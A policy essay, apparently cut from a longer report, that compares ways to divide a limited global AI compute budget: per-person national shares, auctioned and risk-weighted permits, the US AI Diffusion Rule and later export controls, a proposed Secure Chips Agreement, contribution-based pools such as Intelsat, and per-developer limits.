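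A fixed base year disadvantages people born later in growing countries, who were not alive to object when the year was chosen. With the base year at 2026, China would still have 3.4 million H100-equivalents in 2100, or one for every 186 people, while Nigeria would have one for every 820. Shares that began equal would then be more than four times as large for each Chinese citizen as for each Nigerian, because of where births had happened in between.

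Singer saw this problem and suggested basing quotas on a projection of each country's future population instead. If a country's population then turns out larger or smaller than projected, only the shares of its own people change. The weakness is that projections can change a lot. In 2019 the UN expected Nigeria to have 733 million people in 2100. Five years later it expected 477 million, and using the newer figure would have cut Nigeria's quota by roughly a third.

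For compute, there is less need to look that far ahead. A treaty could recalculate shares every five years and count only adults, so a birth would not affect a quota for about 18 years. Governments would have little reason to encourage births to gain compute, and people born after the first division would get a full share when they grew up. However, children, and the countries with the most of them, would have to wait. Growing countries would also gain at the expense of shrinking ones at every recalculation, so China might insist on using population figures from a fixed year.

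Others would also count past use. Chinese scholars, whose work Yu (2015) summarizes, proposed equal cumulative emissions per person from an agreed past year, so countries that have already used more than their share get less of what remains. Applying this rule to a stock of compute would have drastic effects. Suppose the total is 100 million chip-years, the world has used 20 million of them, and the United States accounts for 72% of that, or 14.4 million. Its share of the whole stock on an equal per-person basis is 4.2 million, so it would have exceeded its share by 10.2 million before the treaty began. The comparison with carbon is imperfect, because carbon dioxide from decades ago still warms the planet, while most chips from ten years ago are scrap. But the models, profits and expertise those chips produced remain.

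### Objections to equal shares

The strongest reason to treat compute differently from the atmosphere is that people produce it. Nobody made the oceans that absorb carbon, but Nvidia, TSMC and their customers spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI chips. A company that built a data center seems to have a better claim to it than someone who did not.

One reply is that AI is partly a common product as well. Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* points out that developers trained every large language model on humanity's accumulated writing, code and art, and uses this to defend Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50% public stake in leading AI companies. This is a reasonable argument for sharing AI profits, but a weaker one for equal shares of compute, because people contributed very unequal amounts of text, and a chip used to forecast the weather may not depend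 on anyone's writing.

A better reply is that the treaty divides permission to use compute, which no company produced. Under fishing quotas, similarly, a trawler's owner keeps the boat but has no automatic right to the fish. This answers the objection for chips not yet built. It is less convincing for existing chips, because an American company that had to switch off more than 90% of its hardware would lose most of what it paid for, whatever the treaty called the loss. Compensation or a few years of convergence toward equal shares could address this, and the need for either would fade as the old chips wore out.

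Needs also differ. Singer's eight people all want the same amount of cake, but a country with a large pharmaceutical industry may have more use for compute than one that lives on tourism. *Natural Resources*, an essay on egalitarian theories of resource ownership, notes that egalitarians usually claim equal shares of the benefits of resources, not of the resources themselves, and questions whether anyone would want the world's resources divided equally by weight. On this view, the tourist country should lease out its quota and keep the money. Such trade moves compute to whoever will pay most, who is not always whoever needs it most, so a poor country's hospitals could still lose out to a rich country's advertisers.

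A treaty could instead weight the shares by need. Greenhouse Development Rights was a version of this in climate negotiations. According to Climate Action Network, it based each country's duty to cut emissions on its past emissions and its wealth, ignoring the income and emissions of people below a development threshold. But somebody has to choose the threshold and the weights, which reopens the argument about national needs that Hughes avoided in 1921. Everyone at least accepts the definition of population, even where they dispute the count.

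Finally, poor states may be unable to use their quotas. Nigeria's share with a 2026 base year would be about 580,000 H100-equivalents. That many actual H100s, with their servers and cooling, would need roughly 0.8 gigawatts, perhaps a sixth of what Nigeria's national grid usually delivers. At $25,000 each, the chips would cost nearly $15 billion. T20 Brasil warns that large public investments in compute take money from health care and education in the Global South.

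Nigeria would not have to build anything, however, because people can use compute from thousands of miles away. It could rent out its quota, or place its chips in a country with cheap electricity. It could also share a regional facility with its neighbors, as the T20 brief recommends. Leasing its quota to an American cloud company would still earn Nigeria income and give it a say it does not have now. But whoever hosts the chips can switch them off. A country with a legal right to 580,000 H100-equivalents and no data centers would depend on its tenants to keep paying and on foreign governments to allow the payments.

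## Permits that are sold and traded

A country that leases out its quota is already using a market. Some proposals would use one from the start. The authorities would fix the total and issue permits, and anyone who wanted compute would have to buy them. Nobody needs to know in advance how many buyers there will be, because a newcomer can buy permits from existing holders or at the next auction, and the budget doesn't have to be divided again.

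### How a market makes room

Such a scheme is usually called cap-and-trade. An authority sets a cap, say 20 million H100-equivalents in use during a year, and issues 20 million one-year permits, which it auctions or gives away. Holders may sell permits to one another. At the end of the year each company hands in a permit for every H100-equivalent it ran, and inspectors check the numbers against data center records. A company that has too few permits pays a penalty, which has to be well above the price of a permit or few companies would buy one.

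The price settles where companies want exactly as many permits as exist. Suppose a company would pay $10,000 for its first permit, and $1,000 less for every million it already holds. With *n* identical companies and a cap of *B* million, each ends up with *B*/*n* million permits, and the price in dollars is

*p* = 10,000 − 1,000 × *B*/*n*

Five companies hold 4 million permits each, at $6,000 per permit. If five more arrive, each of the ten holds 2 million, and the price rises to $8,000. This matches an equal division among ten, but nobody had to negotiate it. Real companies differ, so those that earn the most from compute would hold more.

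Trading can accommodate any number of companies, but newcomers still have to pay for their permits, and governments have to decide who gets the money. If the authority had given the first five companies all the permits permanently, the newcomers would pay those companies $80 billion a year for their 10 million permits. If it auctions every permit each year, the newcomers pay that $80 billion to the public, and the first five companies pay the public another $80 billion.

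### National caps and a dividend

One of the most detailed proposals of this kind is part of *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In the scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and delay it until 2040. In the announcement of *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) explain that Plan A is a recommendation, not a prediction. They put the chance that something like it will happen at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

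Under Plan A, countries cap their total production of compute and robots and confine AI-run industry to special economic zones. Companies need permits to build compute or robots, and these permits are "sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded", according to a passage of the scenario quoted by Growiec and colleagues. They found this plan equivalent to a capital tax and a basic income, which is called a "Citizen's Dividend" in the scenario. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), enforcement begins with the chip companies, which may sell only to licensed customers, while auditors from both countries check where the chips go.

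Rodriguez and Cox report that nations use cap-and-trade in compute to limit growth to one doubling a year. They also describe an AI population that doubles once or twice a year. Both could be true even if the population doubles twice, because better software lets the same chips run more AIs. Even one doubling a year would be slower than the recent growth of AI compute, which Stanford HAI puts at 3.3 times a year.

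A cap that grows this fast helps newcomers if the state auctions all the new permits. If the number of permits doubles every year, half of the permits in circulation are always less than a year old. After three years the original permits are only an eighth of the total, so a company that missed the first auction has not missed much. Plan A also helps newcomers by requiring AI companies to make their research public, which lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. A newcomer would not have to rediscover the leaders' methods and could spend its money on chips and permits.

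The dividend starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, according to Astral Codex Ten, which adjusts the figures for a steep fall in other prices. The podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, with Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, gives a figure of $1 million a year, rising to $10 million by 2040. The state pegs the dividend to compute. Two years of doubling would give the state only four times as much compute, but the dividend grows 64-fold. Most of the increase would therefore have to come from a large rise in what the income from each unit of compute can buy, or from the state paying out a larger share of that income. The figures also depend on AI making the economy grow by about 85% in a single year in the early 2030s. If growth were more ordinary, companies would bid much less for permits.

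Another provision is much harder on latecomers. If the deal collapses, the parties are supposed to destroy the data centers they have built since it began, so that nobody can resume the race with many times more compute than before. Companies and countries that were already large in 2029 would fall back to what they had then, but a latecomer whose data centers were all newer would lose all of them. Bidders would presumably pay less for permits that could end this way, but the lower price would do little to help a country that has built its economy on them.

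The parties need this provision because Plan A lets the stock of compute keep growing. Tom Davidson calls the extra compute "dry tinder" because developers could quickly use it for dangerous research if regulation broke down. In *Plan A*, a list of questions for further work, Larsen (2026) suggests a version that would restrain AI mainly by limiting compute, and considers it easier to enforce. But a tighter cap would make permits more expensive and leave fewer new ones to auction each year, so the burden of the extra safety would fall on newcomers.

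### Permits weighted by risk

An ordinary permit costs a careless developer as much as a careful one. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article from February 2026, proposes to charge the careless developer more. A regulator would cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs in a given period. Independent evaluators would then assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings would help set a multiplier:

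permits needed = compute used × risk multiplier

Christoph does not suggest values, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose two developers each plan a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and one permit covers 10²⁴ FLOP at a multiplier of 1. The careful developer, with a multiplier of 0.8, needs 800 permits, while the careless one, with a multiplier of 1.5, needs 1,500. At $100,000 a permit, they pay $80 million and $150 million. The careless developer could save $70 million on this run alone by matching its rival's safeguards, so it would gain from doing so if the improvements cost less than that.

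The multiplier also makes the cap a limit on estimated risk instead of compute, so the permitted amount of compute grows as developers become safer. If the regulator issues 3,000 permits and every developer has a multiplier of 1.5, developers can use a total of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If every multiplier falls to 0.8, they can use 3.75 × 10²⁷. This improves on a plain compute budget if the evaluators are right, but if they become too lenient, the limit loosens without anyone deciding that it should.

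Christoph compares the multiplier to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets, and accepts that these rules have problems with measurement and gaming. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators gave top-rated mortgage securities a risk weight of 20%, compared with 50% for most ordinary home loans. Banks could therefore hold much the same loans with less capital by packaging them as securities. An AI developer might similarly learn to do well on evaluations without becoming much safer.

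It is hard to set a multiplier for newcomers because they have no record to judge. A high one would make them pay more for each FLOP than established rivals do, while a low one would give careless companies a reason to close and reopen under another name. The regulator could require a full evaluation before a company's first large run, but this might cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. Christoph suggests that countries recognize one another's audits, which would at least spare developers from paying for a separate evaluation in each country. Developers whose runs stay below the compute threshold would need no permits. This helps small newcomers, but Christoph warns that large developers might split up their work to stay below the threshold too.

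Christoph would enforce the scheme with random audits and escalating penalties. If audits catch one offender in ten, the fine for evading $150 million worth of permits has to exceed $1.5 billion to make cheating unprofitable. A start-up that couldn't pay such a fine would go bankrupt, so the threat would deter it less than it would Google. The regulator could require a deposit from small companies, but that would add to their cost of entry.

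### A cap on running models

Bornstein and Bedi, whose scheme gives companies free allowances based on current use, would cap only inference, which means running models after training, so a developer could still train a model of any size. They fear that limiting all the compute used for development would damage research. Because they aim to cut emissions and help smaller companies compete, they have less reason to worry about the size of a training run. Kokotajlo is worried about the compute used for development. One of the interim measures in the 80,000 Hours summary would make companies devote 80% of their compute to customers, leaving 20% for research and development.

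Bornstein and Bedi set a company's yearly allowance with the rule

*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*

*O* is the company's output, measured in FLOP. *B* is a benchmark for the power a company should need per FLOP. *C* is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the regulator can raise to reward clean energy or lower to punish violations and monopolistic behavior.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 units of computation, the benchmark is 0.9 allowances per unit, and *C* is 1. The company receives 900 allowances. If it needs only 0.75 per unit, it uses 750 and can sell the other 150. A less efficient company running the same amount but needing 1.2 per unit also receives 900, uses 1,200, and has to buy 300 or run fewer computations. An efficient start-up could earn useful income by selling its surplus allowances.

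However, the benefit may arrive late. Bornstein and Bedi cite the European Union's practice of measuring output by a two-year rolling average. Under this rule, a start-up that ran 100 units in its first year and 200 in its second would receive allowances based on 150 in its third, when it might want to run 400. An established company with falling output would receive more than it needed and could sell the surplus to the start-up.

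The rule doesn't cap *O*, so it works more like what Bornstein and Bedi call a credit program, in which every efficient newcomer earns credits, than like cap-and-trade, in which nobody can create new allowances. An authority could restore the cap by scaling down everyone's allowances whenever the total exceeded it, but then each newcomer would shrink everyone else's allowances, as in any division of a fixed total.

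They offer a proof that companies would use less computation under the scheme. It concerns one company that chooses an amount of computation *x*. More computation improves its AI, with diminishing returns, and each unit costs *a*. The company maximizes

*u* = −*x*⁻ᵏ − *a* × *x*

where *k* is a positive number that describes how quickly the returns diminish. The best choice is

*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k* + 1))

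Under cap-and-trade, each unit also uses up allowances that the company could have sold for a price *b*. The real cost of a unit is therefore *a* + *b*, and the best choice becomes

*x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k* + 1))

The company uses less whenever *b* is above zero. With *k* = 1, *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.03, its use falls from 10 units to 5.

The company's own allowance appears in neither solution. A larger allowance makes the company richer, but running one more unit still costs it *a* + *b*. If that holds in practice, planners can give newcomers whatever share of a fixed total they think fair without making the market work worse.

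But the proof takes the price as given, and in a real market the price depends on how many allowances exist. Suppose ten such companies each receive enough allowances for 8 units. At a price of 0.03, each wants to use 5 and sell the other 3, but nobody wants to buy. The price falls to about 0.006, and each company uses all 8. If each had received enough for 10 or more, the price would be zero and the scheme would have no effect. So the proof shows that a positive price reduces use, but not that this scheme would produce a positive price. It also ignores the number of companies. If each company's use halves while the number of companies triples, total use goes up by half.

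### Buying permits to keep rivals out

Bornstein and Bedi's proof also assumes that no company is large enough to affect the price. That is hard to believe when five companies own 71% of the industry's compute.

A large company may want permits it doesn't intend to use. Suppose a newcomer could earn $9,000 a year with one permit, but would take customers from an incumbent and force it to cut prices, which would cost the incumbent $12,000. The incumbent would then pay up to $12,000 to leave the permit idle, outbidding the newcomer. Trade would therefore leave scarce compute unused, contrary to Christoph's expectation that it would move compute to its most valuable uses.

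Hoarding of this kind is most profitable for a single dominant company. If five incumbents shared the $12,000 loss equally, each would lose only $2,400, so none would pay $9,000 on its own to prevent it, and they would have to collude. But a company may also hoard permits because it expects the price to rise, which requires no collusion.

Bornstein and Bedi's scheme lets companies bank unused allowances for later years, as carbon markets often do. If companies saved 2 million permits a year for five years under a cap of 20 million, they could run 30 million H100-equivalents in the sixth year. Banking matters little for carbon because the climate responds mostly to total emissions over many years, but it would defeat a limit on the speed of AI progress in the year when companies used their savings.

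One remedy is to limit how much anyone can buy. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market among states in the northeastern US, lets no bidder buy more than 25% of the permits in an auction. With the same limit on compute, four companies could still buy everything. A limit of 5% would guarantee at least 20 buyers, but OpenAI's use in December 2025 would have been almost 9% of a 20 million cap. The limit would also have to account for rented compute, because limiting Amazon would restrict what Anthropic could rent from it. To choose the percentage, regulators would need some idea of how many companies the industry ought to have, and a market was supposed to save them from guessing a similar number.

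Short-lived permits seem a better remedy. At $8,000 each, keeping 2 million permits off the market would cost a hoarder $16 billion every year, and its own purchases would push up the price. With permanent permits, it would pay once and might even profit when it sold them. But few investors will finance a data center that might lose its permission to operate after twelve months.

Recurring auctions of somewhat longer permits could meet both concerns. If permits last five years and a fifth expire each year, an authority with a cap of 20 million auctions 4 million a year. A newcomer never waits more than a year for a large sale, and an incumbent that wants to keep others out has to win every auction. A builder can still count on its permits for most of the useful life of its chips.

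Regulators could also take back idle permits, though a company hoarding them might run pointless calculations to keep them. Bornstein and Bedi's suggestion of lowering *C* for monopolistic companies might backfire, because a company with fewer free allowances has to buy more, which raises the price for newcomers unless the regulator puts the allowances it withheld back on the market.

### Newcomers who cannot pay

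None of these remedies helps a newcomer that is too poor to bid. An established company can finance its bids from profits, while a start-up with a better idea may have to borrow at high interest. Letting buyers pay yearly instead of in advance would reduce but not remove this disadvantage.

The auction revenue could also be shared equally among everyone on Earth. Suppose a world authority sells 20 million one-year permits at $8,000 each and distributes the $160 billion this way. Each person gets about $19. Nigeria's 242 million people get about $4.7 billion, enough to buy some 580,000 permits, the same number they would have received if the permits themselves had been divided equally per person. If rich companies bid the price up to $16,000, the dividend doubles too, and Nigerians can still afford the same number. They would also have to pay for chips and electricity, but they could choose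 to spend the money on something else.

Neither Plan A nor Christoph goes this far. Plan A pays non-Americans a smaller dividend than Americans, but only to keep the scenario plausible, according to a LessWrong comment under *job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of agi*. Christoph would spend auction revenue on auditing and AI infrastructure in countries that lack them. This would help those countries supervise and use AI, but not outbid anyone for a large training run.

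A permit system can exempt small users more simply by regulating mainly specialized AI chips, as Plan A does according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Someone with an ordinary laptop would not need a permit. A newcomer could start on a laptop, but would enter the auction once it needed a data center.

### The first split between countries

Companies can trade permits only after somebody has set a cap, and in Plan A each country has its own cap. Astral Codex Ten explains why the growth of those caps matters. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would grow about ninefold in ten years, and America could easily crush China. Equal growth limits would prevent that, but they would also preserve America's lead in compute of about seven to one.

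In Astral Codex Ten's account, countries other than the two largest powers join as observers with little real vote and agree to follow the rules in exchange for data centers on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this treats Taiwan and other third parties as peripheral. The package may be worth a great deal to a poor country, but the two largest powers grant it, and a latecomer cannot obtain it by outbidding anyone.

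Governments could let companies trade permits across borders, or replace the national caps with a single world auction. The initial split between countries would then have less effect on where the compute ends up, but just as much on who gets paid. With trading, each country's cap would determine how many permits it could sell, and a world auction would need a rule for dividing the revenue. Governments might also forbid sales to rivals, for the same reasons that the United States restricts chip exports. A start-up in Lagos could then have the money to buy permits but find nobody allowed to sell it any until Nigeria had negotiated its own cap.

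## Shares for members who meet conditions or contribute

Some proposals would divide the whole budget among actors that earn a share by running AI safely, allying themselves with the right governments or paying into a common project. Nobody would have a claim merely by existing, so planners would have to provide only for actors that qualify.

Supporters argue that shares of compute should come with conditions because everyone else is exposed to what the recipient does with it. Per-person shares would give a government its quota whether or not it inspected its data centers, and most auctions would sell to anyone with the money, though Christoph would charge careless developers more. A growing number of actors is less alarming if each one has to show that it can control its chips before it gets them. Conditions also give latecomers a way to qualify, such as passing a safety law, whereas a country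 cannot change how many chips it had in a past base year.

### America's country ceilings

The nearest thing to a national compute quota so far was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, published it in January 2025. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) sorts countries into three groups:

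| Destination | Imports of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| 18 allies and partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No national ceiling |
| Most other countries | About 50,000 H100s each for 2025–2027, then refusal |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and Macau | Refusal in nearly all cases |

BIS measured the ceilings in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the ceiling of 790 million TPP for all three years came to roughly 50,000 H100s. Chips imported before 2025 did not count, and a licensed chip normally counted toward the ceiling of the country that hosted it.

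Every country in the middle group had the same ceiling of 50,000 H100s. India could have imported one for about every 30,000 people, and Malta one for every 11. Countries could not use each other's unused allowance, so a country that imported no chips until 2027 would still have had its full 50,000. But if world compute kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about 35-fold in three years, and the fixed ceiling would become a much smaller share of it.

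A government that gave the United States formal assurances could have its national ceiling raised by up to 100%. A company that met BIS's conditions could get its own allowance in a particular country, starting at about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and rising to 320,000 in 2027. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that these allowances were separate from the national ceilings. A country with three approved companies could have had 960,000 H100s in 2027 on top of its national ceiling of 50,000. The allowance depended on the date, not on how long a company had been in the program, so a company approved in 2027 could have started at 320,000.

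Companies based in the United States or the 18 favored countries could apply for a worldwide authorization. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI compute in those 19 countries and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside them. American companies also had to keep half of it in the United States. A company with a million H100s could have installed 70,000 in Nigeria, more than Nigeria's own ceiling. Small buyers could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a license.

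The country ceilings did not limit the world total. A hundred countries at their ceilings would have held 5 million H100s in total, and allies and approved companies could have added any number more. The rule did more to preserve the share of compute located in the United States and allied countries, since an approved cloud company would have kept most of its compute there however much it built.

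BIS said it wanted to give industry a predictable three years while reducing the risks from "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and largest clusters. The ceilings also gave foreign governments and companies a reason to adopt American security standards, because those that did could get more chips.

Many American technology companies had warned that the rule would harm them, according to National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that countries in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers. The favored group included only ten of the European Union's 27 members and left out NATO allies such as Poland and Portugal, and the European Commission complained.

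The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it was dropping the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the Commerce Department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and undermined diplomatic relations. No country reached its ceiling, so the episode is better evidence about the politics of such quotas than about their effects.

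### The export rules since then

The new administration gave more priority to selling chips. Its July 2025 executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* called for worldwide adoption of American AI, partly to strengthen relations with allies.

BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026, in a new rule that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarizes. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to China and several groups of countries, including much of the Middle East. BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the list because it feared that buyers there would pass the chips on to others. Because the national ceilings are gone, a government in one of these countries cannot look up how many chips its companies may buy.

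The new rule also covers rented compute. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import. Exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or another embargoed country. BIS (2026) said this would stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the restrictions.

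In January 2026, BIS introduced a volume limit on direct chip sales to China. It began to consider licenses for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, provided that shipments of a product to China totaled no more than half the computing power American customers had received from that product. Every two such chips sold in the United States therefore allowed one to be sold to China, much as Germany's naval limit rose with Britain's fleet. The rule limited China's purchases relative to America's but set no fixed total for either country.

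### The Secure Chips Agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes turning export controls into an international agreement with conditions that any state could try to meet. Each government would first require its own developers to notify it before very large training runs, report on their security and data centers, and share safety test results. An International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set common standards and check that governments enforced them.

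The members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. Belfield takes this rule from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only under international safeguards. A state that failed could reform its rules and ask the members to reassess it.

Belfield gives several reasons to expect this to work. Only a few places make the chips or the equipment for them, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so the agreement could start with a small group. Chips go out of date quickly, so a state that stockpiled them and then broke the rules could not stay competitive for long. Governments that regulate their own developers would not want to supply a "compute haven" that attracted business by having no rules. The agreement would not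 affect ordinary electronics, since it covers fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

A certified state could buy as many chips as it liked, so a new member would affect the others only by adding to the wait for Nvidia's chips. This makes it easy to admit new states, but it doesn't limit the world's compute. To do that, members would also have to agree on a total and how to divide it.

Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, but judged in 2024 that smuggling under the existing controls was fairly minor. That judgment is harder to defend now that smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's compute. To counter smuggling, Belfield proposes random audits, a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique number, and perhaps features on the chips that report their location. A registry would not stop the other ways around the agreement, which are making chips domestically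 and finding methods that need fewer of them.

### Shares in proportion to contribution

Members can also earn a share by paying for it. EuroHPC, a partnership between the European Union and individual countries, divides time on its supercomputers this way. The EU pays up to half the cost of the largest machines and gets a matching share of their time, which researchers across the participating countries can apply to use. The countries that host a machine divide the rest. At LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that several countries financed together, each country's share depends on how much it contributed. A researcher whose government paid nothing toward LUMI can still apply for time from the EU's half.

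Intelsat adjusted ownership as members' needs changed. Governments set it up in 1964 to run communications satellites jointly, and it became a private company in 2001. At first the American member, Comsat, owned 61%. Countries that joined later could have no more than 17% between them, so Comsat's share could never fall below about half.

Permanent agreements replaced this arrangement in 1973 and set each member's ownership share equal to its share of total use, with a minimum of 0.05%. Intelsat recalculated the shares every year and whenever a member joined or left, and members whose shares rose paid those whose shares fell. Comsat's share had dropped to about a quarter by the early 1980s, and the members never had to renegotiate the formula. Abecassis and colleagues list Intelsat among the precedents for developing AI jointly, along with Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN.

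If a formula weights each member by its use, a newcomer reduces everyone else's share by the same proportion. Suppose three members own 100,000 chips and use 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 of them. A fourth country wants to join and use 25,000. Its share would be 25,000/125,000, or 20%, and the others' shares would fall from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 24% and 16%.

If the members are free to buy more chips, the newcomer pays $2.5 billion for another 25,000. The first three keep their 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 chips, and only their percentage shares fall. If a treaty caps the total at 100,000, the newcomer buys 20,000 of the existing chips for $2 billion. The first three receive $1 billion, $600 million and $400 million, and keep 40,000, 24,000 and 16,000 chips.

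Dividing shares by contribution therefore makes room for newcomers easily when their money adds to what the members share. When the total is capped, it amounts to forcing existing members to sell to newcomers at an agreed price. This is still better for a newcomer than a market in which a rival can refuse to sell, but a member that could earn more from a chip than the formula pays for it will resent having to sell. Members might also run pointless calculations to raise their share. Intelsat's rule discourages this because a member has to buy any increase.

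Contribution rules favor rich countries almost by definition. Under Intelsat's minimum, a small country could have joined the $10 billion pool for $5 million, but it would have received only 50 chips. At CERN, by contrast, members pay roughly in proportion to national income, while committees choose experiments largely on scientific merit. A compute pool could likewise charge members what they can afford and allocate machine time on a different basis.

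Abecassis and colleagues suggest a broader definition of contribution, in which members of their proposed partnership could provide money, chips, data or talent. Each member's access to the resulting models and its licensing rights would scale with its contribution. That would help a country with good researchers and few data centers, but the founders would need to agree on how to value research talent relative to chips.

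### One project instead of many shares

A joint project can avoid dividing part of the budget. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people will use it. The cost of running it, however, rises with the number of users. If ten countries each had a quota of 10²⁶ FLOP for training, they could train ten similar models or pool their quotas for one run of 10²⁷ FLOP. An eleventh country that joined later could use the finished model without another training run.

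The members would still have to divide the compute needed to run the model. That could be most of the budget if they wanted millions of AI agents, and it would grow with each new member. A pooled run would also be ten times larger than any country could do alone, so ten separate quotas might be safer if the main danger comes from the most capable single model. Belfield, who also proposes an American-led project with allies and companies, sees an advantage in concentrating the largest runs in a few places with very strong security.

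If countries could join for free after a model was trained, each would have a reason to wait for others to pay. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, or $660 million each for ten equal members. If an eleventh member later paid $600 million, divided equally among the first ten, each of them would get $60 million back and all eleven would have paid the same. The price of joining should fall as the model ages, though, because a two-year-old model may not be worth much.

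For the countries Abecassis and colleagues have in mind, pooling is mainly a way to become a serious claimant. By their figures, the large known clusters in the United States had 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, while those in the other G7 countries had 79,000. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but OpenAI alone was probably using more computing power than that in 2025. Abecassis and colleagues accept that the partnership could not match American spending and propose that it bet on better methods and reliability instead.

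They would allow different levels of membership, from founders to research partners, and let the founders decide whether to license the models, release them openly or run them centrally. A member that joined late could therefore have little say over what it was paying for. But they also argue that members with different interests would find it harder than a single state would to decide to withhold a model from outsiders.

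### Who writes the conditions

An obvious objection to conditional access is that members can choose conditions that keep others out. Belfield expects critics to compare the Secure Chips Agreement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows only some states to have nuclear weapons. The treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, so no other country can qualify through good behavior.

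American export rules partly support the objection. To get its own allowance under the Diffusion Rule, a company had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips from Chinese firms. That condition had a security purpose, but it would also have protected Nvidia's sales. Even an approved company needed separate permission to train the most advanced closed models outside the favored countries. An Indian company that met every security standard would still have needed U.S. permission to train such a model in India.

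Similarly, the November 2026 rule now requires a Malaysian company to get a license to import advanced chips into Malaysia, but exempts qualifying American companies there as long as the exporter reports the sale. Conditions can also change after a company has invested. Data centers already providing large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue.

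One government wrote all these rules for its own security, which is a good reason to prefer an international agency with open criteria. Belfield points out that current controls cut China off from the most advanced chips, whereas the Secure Chips Agreement would at least give it a way to regain access. This is a fair reply, but Belfield also thinks the agency would probably begin with US allies and without China, so China would have to trust its rivals to judge its regulations fairly.

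The rules for admitting members matter as much as the criteria. Any country in the International Telecommunication Union could join Intelsat without a vote, and well over a hundred did. The Soviet Union stayed out for decades, partly because a share based on its small international traffic would have given it little influence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports, admits countries only by consensus. India applied in 2016, and China has blocked it ever since, citing India's refusal to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

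To stay open to new members, a chip agreement would need a rule closer to Intelsat's. It could publish its tests, have inspectors decide instead of members, and admit any state that passed. It would also need deadlines, because delay can keep a newcomer out as effectively as refusal. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. The Diffusion Rule called for decisions on complete applications for worldwide authorizations within 30 days, but companies outside the favored countries first needed an arrangement between their government and Washington, for which the rule set no deadline.

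Even tests set in good faith can exclude poor countries, because inspectors and secure data centers are expensive. Members could pay these costs, or certify a regional facility that several countries share.

Members are much more tempted to exclude applicants when the total is fixed. If ten certified states divided 20 million H100-equivalents equally, admitting an eleventh would reduce each member's share by about 180,000. At $25,000 a chip, each would lose $4.5 billion in hardware, which is a strong reason to find fault with the applicant's safety law. Without a cap, the applicant would be another customer for the members' chips.

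Members also have a reason to admit applicants, because a state outside the agreement is not bound by it. A small country with no chip industry can do little about its exclusion, but China makes some of its own AI chips. An agreement that excluded China would limit its imports but leave it free to make as many chips as its factories could produce. The members would then have to either count those chips against the world total and accept smaller shares, or let the total rise.

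## Limits on each actor that leave the total open

Some proposals deliberately let the total rise. They set a per-actor limit, which applies equally to every present and future developer, rather than dividing a fixed total among them. Speed limits work the same way. Authorities set them without knowing how many people will drive, and the limit doesn't drop when more people start driving.

A limit on each actor avoids most of the disputes that come with dividing a budget. Nobody gains by buying chips before a base year, governments have no census to argue over, and members have no shares to protect by rejecting applicants. A company that starts in 2030 gets the same allowance as Google, without reducing Google's. The rule also suits people who think the danger depends mostly on how each developer behaves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier,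 Part 2* (2026) that how developers build powerful AI matters enormously when a sizable number of them can do it.

### Ceilings on a single training run

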